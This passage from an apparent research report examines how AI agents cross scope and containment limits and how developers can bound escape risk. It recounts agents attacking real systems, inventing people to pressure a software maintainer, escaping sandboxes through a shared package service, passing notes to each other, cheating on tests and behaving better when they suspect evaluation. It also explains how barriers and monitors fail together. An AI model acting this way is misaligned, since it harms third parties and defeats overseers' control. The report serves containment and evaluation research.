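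These rates may be cause for alarm, because the models probably would not always behave well in a real setting. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 kept calling the live internet a simulation while it attacked real systems. It is less clear how the newer models would behave, since they concluded less often that the exercise was simulated and were less likely to do serious harm even when they reached that conclusion.

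### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic had tested each of its models for misbehavior before releasing it, but those tests did not lead it to expect misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and that could not be solved within the exercise's scope.

The history of Mythos 5 shows how little the earlier tests could detect. Anthropic trained one version of the model on a few tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It trained a second version without those tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that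 dropping those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

A good score on a willingness test is therefore another clean record, limited to the situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic has added the three new scenarios to its standard pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

AISI accidentally obtained a measurement outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

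The agents went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, but no technical barrier enforced that scope. AISI had allowed them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, which means none of this was a containment failure.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates consistent with the count) of 4.0% to 14.6%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

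| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs, about 26 would probably have gone wrong.

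The intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents used the accounts and materials it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one affected run, used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 18%.

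AISI found several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the internet.

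AISI also reports that no agent in these runs tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from the institute's own systems. The agents had less reason to try because they could already reach the internet. The 122 runs therefore didn't test that barrier, even though some agents were willing to ignore limits.

### A larger test of the same behavior

AISI then examined whether Mythos 5's behavior was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

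Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 made none in 500. By the rule of three, the upper bounds on their attack rates are 1% and 0.6%, or somewhat more because the runs share scenarios. But Opus 5.5 held back mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might well attack in a setting where those obstacles were smaller, as might a more skilled successor that could overcome them. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of room for reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

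AISI's results differ sharply from Anthropic's for some of the same models. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of Anthropic's runs but delivered malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's. For Opus 5, the figures were 31% and 1%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Anthropic also counted steps such as faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. The scenarios and auditors also differed, so neither figure is a general rate at which Mythos 5.1 crosses boundaries.

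The choice of scenarios can change the measured rate even within one study. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), an earlier account of AISI's test, used two sets of scenarios for its main results, one of which contained the 10 that had most often produced out-of-scope behavior. This is a sensible way to find out what a model might do, but it gives a higher rate than typical scenarios would.

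Asking models what they would do can't replace these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the worst of the July runs just before the attack and added up to 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Five of the six other models also often attacked when they said that an attack would harm someone, although for three of those five, the gap between what they said and what they did shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Since all these replays began in the middle of an attack, they show how often a model continues an attack, not how often it starts one.

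An earlier AISI study of cheating in hacking tests had a similar result. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it knows it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, so the test overstates how often it would attack in reality. If the model instead thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates that rate.

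Models now commonly suspect that their environment is fake or that their alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were made up, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it recognised one 45% of the time when questioned afterwards. The newer Claude models suspected such a test much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better recognition of tests.

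A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the measured rate.

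The correction could be large. Suppose a model makes no attempts in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1%. Suppose also that it recognised the test in 270 of those runs and would have behaved well in them however it usually behaves. Then only 30 runs are informative, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

Suppose another model decides in 60% of test runs that it is in a simulation, and makes an attempt in half of those runs and no others, so its measured attempt rate is 30%. Its rate in real use depends on how often it mistakes a real setting for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for this kind of reasoning in the company's internal use of its models. At that frequency, the attempt rate would be about 0.4%. It could be far higher in a hacking exercise with an accidental internet connection, as Mythos 5 demonstrated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore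 recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### How far an attempt rate carries over

Small changes in the instructions can also change the rate. Anthropic replayed the incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its target's. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding proof that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were limited to reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

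Such instructions may lose their effect as a task goes on. Immediately before a harmful step, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, and the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Many agents work for hundreds of turns, so a test that states the rule just before a chance to break it could badly underestimate how often they break it.

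How often agents try to escape affects how much a clean record shows about the barrier. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 coding jobs in a sandbox and records no escapes. Suppose also that 100 of the jobs are impossible without leaving the sandbox, that the agents try to leave only in those, and that someone would notice every escape. If the agents try as often as Sonnet 4.6 did in Anthropic's coding scenario, the record contains 70 attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 4% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. At Opus 5's rate, there are 15 attempts and the bound is about 18%. At the 0% measured for Mythos 5.1, there are no attempts, so the record provides no evidence about the barrier.

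The developer should still prefer the model that doesn't try to escape, but can't assume the same sandbox would contain a different model, or even the same model in a hacking exercise.

The number of attempts also depends on the share of jobs that are impossible. If a broken tool raised that share from 1% to 10%, agents like Sonnet 4.6 would make 700 attempts instead of 70. Developers can estimate the share from their own logs by counting the runs in which a file was missing, a service was down or the task had no permitted solution. They can then combine it with the results of a willingness test that uses the same model, tools and instructions to estimate roughly how often agents have tried to cross the barrier.

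## Safety cases and formal proof as evidence of containment

Any estimate of how often agents try to escape rests partly on judgement. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that other people can check it. The developer makes a claim about the safety of a particular system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

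### A small containment case

Suppose a developer plans to give a coding agent 100,000 jobs in a sandbox and wants to claim that the chance of any escape is at most 5%. The table splits this top claim into four sub-claims. If all of them are true, the agent makes at most 150 attempts, each with at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of success. The expected number of escapes is then at most 0.05, so the chance of any escape is at most 5%.

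| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents will make at most 150 attempts | Willingness tests, and a count of impossible jobs in old logs | The model recognised the tests and behaved unusually well |
| Each attempt has at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of success | Attacks by skilled testers, and proofs about parts of the barrier | The agent is better at attacking than the testers |
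| The sandbox in use matches the one that testers attacked | Automatic checks of its settings before each run | Someone opens a connection after the check |
| The model, tools and mix of jobs will stay the same | Rules about who may change them | An update replaces the model halfway through |

Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. Detection isn't in the table because noticing an escape doesn't prevent it. But without good detection, the developer might never learn that the top claim was false.

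A clean record would be evidence for the sub-claim in the second row. In the earlier example of 10,000 coding jobs, a clean record with 15 attempts put an upper bound of about 18% on an attempt's chance of success, which is more than 500 times too high to support this sub-claim. Supporting it from the record alone would take about six million clean jobs. The 10,000 jobs do rule out a barrier that stops only half of all attempts, since it would produce a record this clean only about once in 33,000 times. The record is a useful check for gross faults, but nearly all the support for a figure like 1 in 3,000 must come from other evidence.

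### Three ways to argue that agents will stay inside

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the safety arguments a developer can make about an advanced AI system. For a sandbox, the main arguments are that the agent lacks the skill to get out, that the barrier would stop it if it tried, and that it would not try.

A developer needs more than a few failed attempts to argue that an agent lacks the skill to escape. Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure in which a red team lists the strategies that an unrestricted model could use, then designs simpler tasks that any model capable of those strategies should manage. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of these tasks. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't carry out the listed strategies, though the team may have missed some. Such evidence can become outdated within months, as it did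 for the hardest scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench. Models have since broken out of real sandboxes, so this argument now works only for much weaker models.

An argument that relies on the barrier assumes that some agents will try to get out, using the best strategy they have. Red-teamers play the part of the agent, and the developer has to show that these red-teamers are at least as good at finding ways out as the agent would be. As models improve, a red team's failure to get through the barrier becomes weaker evidence, even though the barrier itself is no weaker. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July 2026, and its agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. Developers can use AI models as red-teamers, but the newest model may be better at finding ways out than any model available to test its sandbox. They could have the new model attack its own sandbox, but they would then need a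 second sandbox around the first.

To argue that an agent would not try to escape, a developer needs evidence of good behavior in many situations and a reason to expect the same behavior in use. Clymer and colleagues warn that the agent's real work may differ from the tests, and that a rare input may trigger bad behavior that no test revealed. A model may also be faking good behavior while it waits for an opportunity. They expect that ruling this out will require fundamental research advances.

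The 2026 incidents show how much an agent's behavior can depend on its task. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning. Short, easy tests could therefore be misleading about an agent that will work for hours. But greater capability doesn't always weaken this argument. In Anthropic's coding jobs, Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

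Clymer and colleagues expect developers to base their safety arguments mostly on models' lack of skill at first, then on barriers, and then on good behavior as models become more powerful. Eventually, developers may have to ask trusted AI advisers whether other AI systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

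Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI rely too much on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when people tested it. A sandbox record with no escapes is much like a series of test flights. For AI agents, the equivalent decisions might be to remove network connections they don't need, to check that every task has a solution, and to let agents give up on broken tasks. A developer can explain in advance why each of these should reduce the risk.

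Researchers also disagree about who should look for weak points in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues want an independent team to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. Outside critics seem important whatever format they use, because a developer who has watched 10,000 runs without an escape will find it hard to imagine how the next one could go wrong.

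### How sure each part has to be

When every part of a safety case must be true, an assessor needs more confidence in each part than in the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model lacked the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

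By the same calculation, each of the four sub-claims in the containment example needs about 98.7% confidence. In a case with 100 sub-claims, each would need 99.95%. A figure like that would be hard to defend for a claim such as "the model did not recognise the tests."

Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can reach such high confidence in judgements about an uncertain future. They experimented with replacing human experts with a panel of language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but the whole panel could still be wrong in the same direction. They found it hard to get credible numbers, though trying to get them helped improve the safety case.

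A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim, such as "at most one escape in 100,000 jobs" instead of "no escapes." But even a small chance that the argument is wrong can exceed the risk stated in its conclusion.

Another is to support the same claim in several ways. The 99.3% figure applies when an argument needs all its parts to hold. Suppose instead a developer is 80% sure that agents won't try to escape and 80% sure that the barrier would stop any that did. If the two doubts are unrelated, there is only a 4% chance that both beliefs are wrong. But the doubts may well be related, because a model much more capable than the developer thinks could both recognise tests of its willingness to escape and get through the barrier.

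### Why observation cannot settle the matter

Longer observation can't remove all of these doubts. Herley (2016) notes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident. This neither proves that the password is secure nor refutes the claim that it is insecure.

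Herley is mainly concerned with claims that a precaution is *necessary*. An escape would refute the claim "this sandbox will hold," but nothing could refute "without a second barrier, agents will escape" unless the claim came with a deadline, because the escape could always happen later. New attacks can therefore add precautions to the list, but no observation can remove one. For example, experts advise people to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with reasonably strong random passwords, that would mean remembering as much information as the first 1,362 places of pi.

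Containment precautions cost money and make agents less useful, so a developer who can't tell which ones work may well drop an effective one.

Herley's partial answer is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make an observable difference. A developer might claim that a particular model, told to escape and given 100 million tokens per attempt, will get out of a new sandbox in fewer than 5% of attempts. At 95% confidence, 59 independent attempts with no escapes would support this claim, and ten escapes in 59 attempts would refute it. The claim has to specify the attacker and the setting. If it refers to "a sufficiently motivated attacker," people can always argue about whether the attacker in the test was motivated enough. The developer's claim doesn't cover a better model or a larger token budget, so the developer has to test again when either changes.

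In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) tries to explain why security guarantees keep failing. He describes nine challenges in three groups.

The first group concerns what "secure" means. People may not know every property that a system needs, or may not define one precisely enough to check. In 2018 Google released a phone tool for cropping images, and only in 2023 did researchers discover that it left the parts users had cropped out in the file. Similarly, OpenAI intended to keep its agents apart but hadn't expected them to leave each other messages in a service meant for installing software.

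Analysts always work with a simplified model of the system, and an attacker can exploit whatever the model leaves out. Böhme cites researchers who found nine assumptions in the formal proofs behind two security designs and showed that an attacker could exploit every one. Anthropic's tests at Irregular also relied on a false assumption, that the internet connection was closed. Tests also cover only some of the things a program can do. Years of automated testing missed a one-line bug in a widely used security program, and someone eventually found it by reading the code carefully.

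The third group concerns people and their incentives. Everyone has to trust some tools and suppliers, and users often prefer speed to security. Microsoft's browser security team found that turning off one optimisation could block half of the attacks on Chrome seen in real use. Böhme also argues that a system may look secure only until somebody has an incentive to attack it. A record of no escapes has the same problem if the agents had no reason to leave.

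Böhme compares security methods to a fishing net that some fish will always slip through, but he doesn't conclude that guarantees are worthless. He suggests that developers keep looking for attacks that succeed despite the protection and, when they find one, repair both the system and the method that failed to prevent it. OpenAI closed the known routes through its package service in July. Under Böhme's approach, it would also have asked why earlier testing had missed them, which might have led it to the one that remained.

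### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input to a program, which testing almost never can. The developer states mathematically the rules the program must follow, meaning what it must always or never do, and builds a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. A proof then shows that, in this model, no input within the stated limits can make the program break those rules.

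A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core) that controls what each program can reach, as a sandbox's kernel must. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that pace, about 435 lines of code per person-year, verifying ten million lines would take some 23,000 person-years, and Linux is longer than that.

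AI has greatly reduced the work that formal proof takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the entry points that fuzzers use to test these libraries. They show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 megabytes. No fuzzer could try all of those inputs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proofs at a billion lines.

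Proofs like these could help containment because, by Böhme's figure, memory errors account for about 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in practice. But Anthropic's proofs cover libraries, not sandboxes. They also assume a modelled Linux environment on a RISC-V processor, so they don't cover flaws in the real Linux kernel, and most servers use x86 processors. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof to cover a Linux process running a complete x86 program of a common kind. Like Anthropic's proofs, it deals with the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler.

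A valid proof can still be about the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

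More proof can't close this gap completely. Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof gives certainty only about what follows from its assumptions. People can learn whether a real machine fits those assumptions only by observation.

In 2013 researchers proved that seL4 enforced limits on which programs could learn or change which information. Four years later, others discovered that attackers could infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor's work took. The proof was correct, but its model left out timing. A program that leaks information this way uses one of Lampson's covert channels. To restore the guarantee, the seL4 team would have to describe every way a secret can affect timing, which is hard for the same reason that completing Lampson's list of channels was. Böhme still ranks seL4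 among the most secure systems ever built.

### Which escapes a proof would have stopped

A proof of isolation for a sandbox would show that a program inside can affect the outside only through listed channels. It would rule out breakouts through the sandbox's own code, as long as the real machine matched the proof's model of it. It would not limit what agents do through those channels. The table applies this to the main cases of 2026.

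| Case | Would a proof about the sandbox software have prevented it? | What else the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over the virtual machine around their sandbox, 9 July | Probably | Any kernel the sandbox relies on |
| OpenAI's agents get online, 26 May and 8 July | No | The package service |
| OpenAI's agents share a message board | No | Communication through permitted services |
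| Claude models get online during Irregular's tests | No | The actual network settings |
| An OpenAI agent questions an outside chatbot, 20 September | No | The network filter and its rules |

On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls then blocked one of them from reaching the internet, but it got online by attacking the package service, which the sandbox needed access to. A proof about the sandbox software might have stopped the takeover of the virtual machine, but other agents had got online through the package service the day before.

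The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to create their first message board. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the package service so that they could install software, and they used it to leave each other notes. In May, some agents that were also allowed to browse the web through a controlled service used it to create material on Hugging Face with other people's exposed login credentials. A proof that agents could reach only the approved services would have remained true throughout.

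For the tests at Irregular, a proof that assumed the internet connection was closed would have been valid but useless, because the connection was open. Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run would have taken much less work and been more effective.

### Layers that fail together

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable, and recommended several independent controls for each security goal. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of two independent barriers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both.

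Multiplying like this is a mistake if the barriers can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose that in 1 attempt in 1,000, an agent finds an administrator's password that opens both barriers. Each barrier still fails in 1% of attempts overall, but both fail together in about 11 attempts in 10,000, eleven times the rate that multiplying gives. If the same password opens a third barrier that also fails in 1% of attempts, adding it lowers the figure only to about 10 in 10,000, whereas multiplying the three failure rates would give one in a million.

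The chance that an attempt gets past both barriers is the first barrier's failure rate multiplied by the second barrier's failure rate among attempts that got past the first. That second rate is often higher than the barrier's ordinary failure rate, because an agent that has defeated one barrier is probably more skilled and persistent than most.

In the Hugging Face incident, the package service was a common cause of failure. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that the agents on the message board were in separate sandboxes. But those sandboxes shared the service, so one agent's discovery could weaken the containment of all the others. OpenAI later removed the service from this research environment and put every run there inside a lightweight virtual machine.

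A decision by the developer can also be a common cause of failure. OpenAI's request filters, standing instructions and action reviewer were nominally separate safeguards, but OpenAI left all three out of the ExploitGym runs because it wanted to measure its agents' full ability.

A clean record gives little evidence about backup barriers, since agents may never have reached them. Herley illustrates this with lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. A developer can test a second barrier by starting an agent past the first and measuring how often it gets further. The test should use an agent that can defeat the first barrier unaided, because weaker agents would rarely reach the second in real use.

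The developer should also look for single faults that would disable several layers at once, such as a shared password or a flaw in a shared kernel, and estimate how likely each one is. They will have to repeat this as the system changes because, as OpenAI points out, a series of seemingly unrelated changes can accidentally open a gap. If one fault would disable every layer, adding another layer that is vulnerable to it can't reduce the risk below the probability of that fault.
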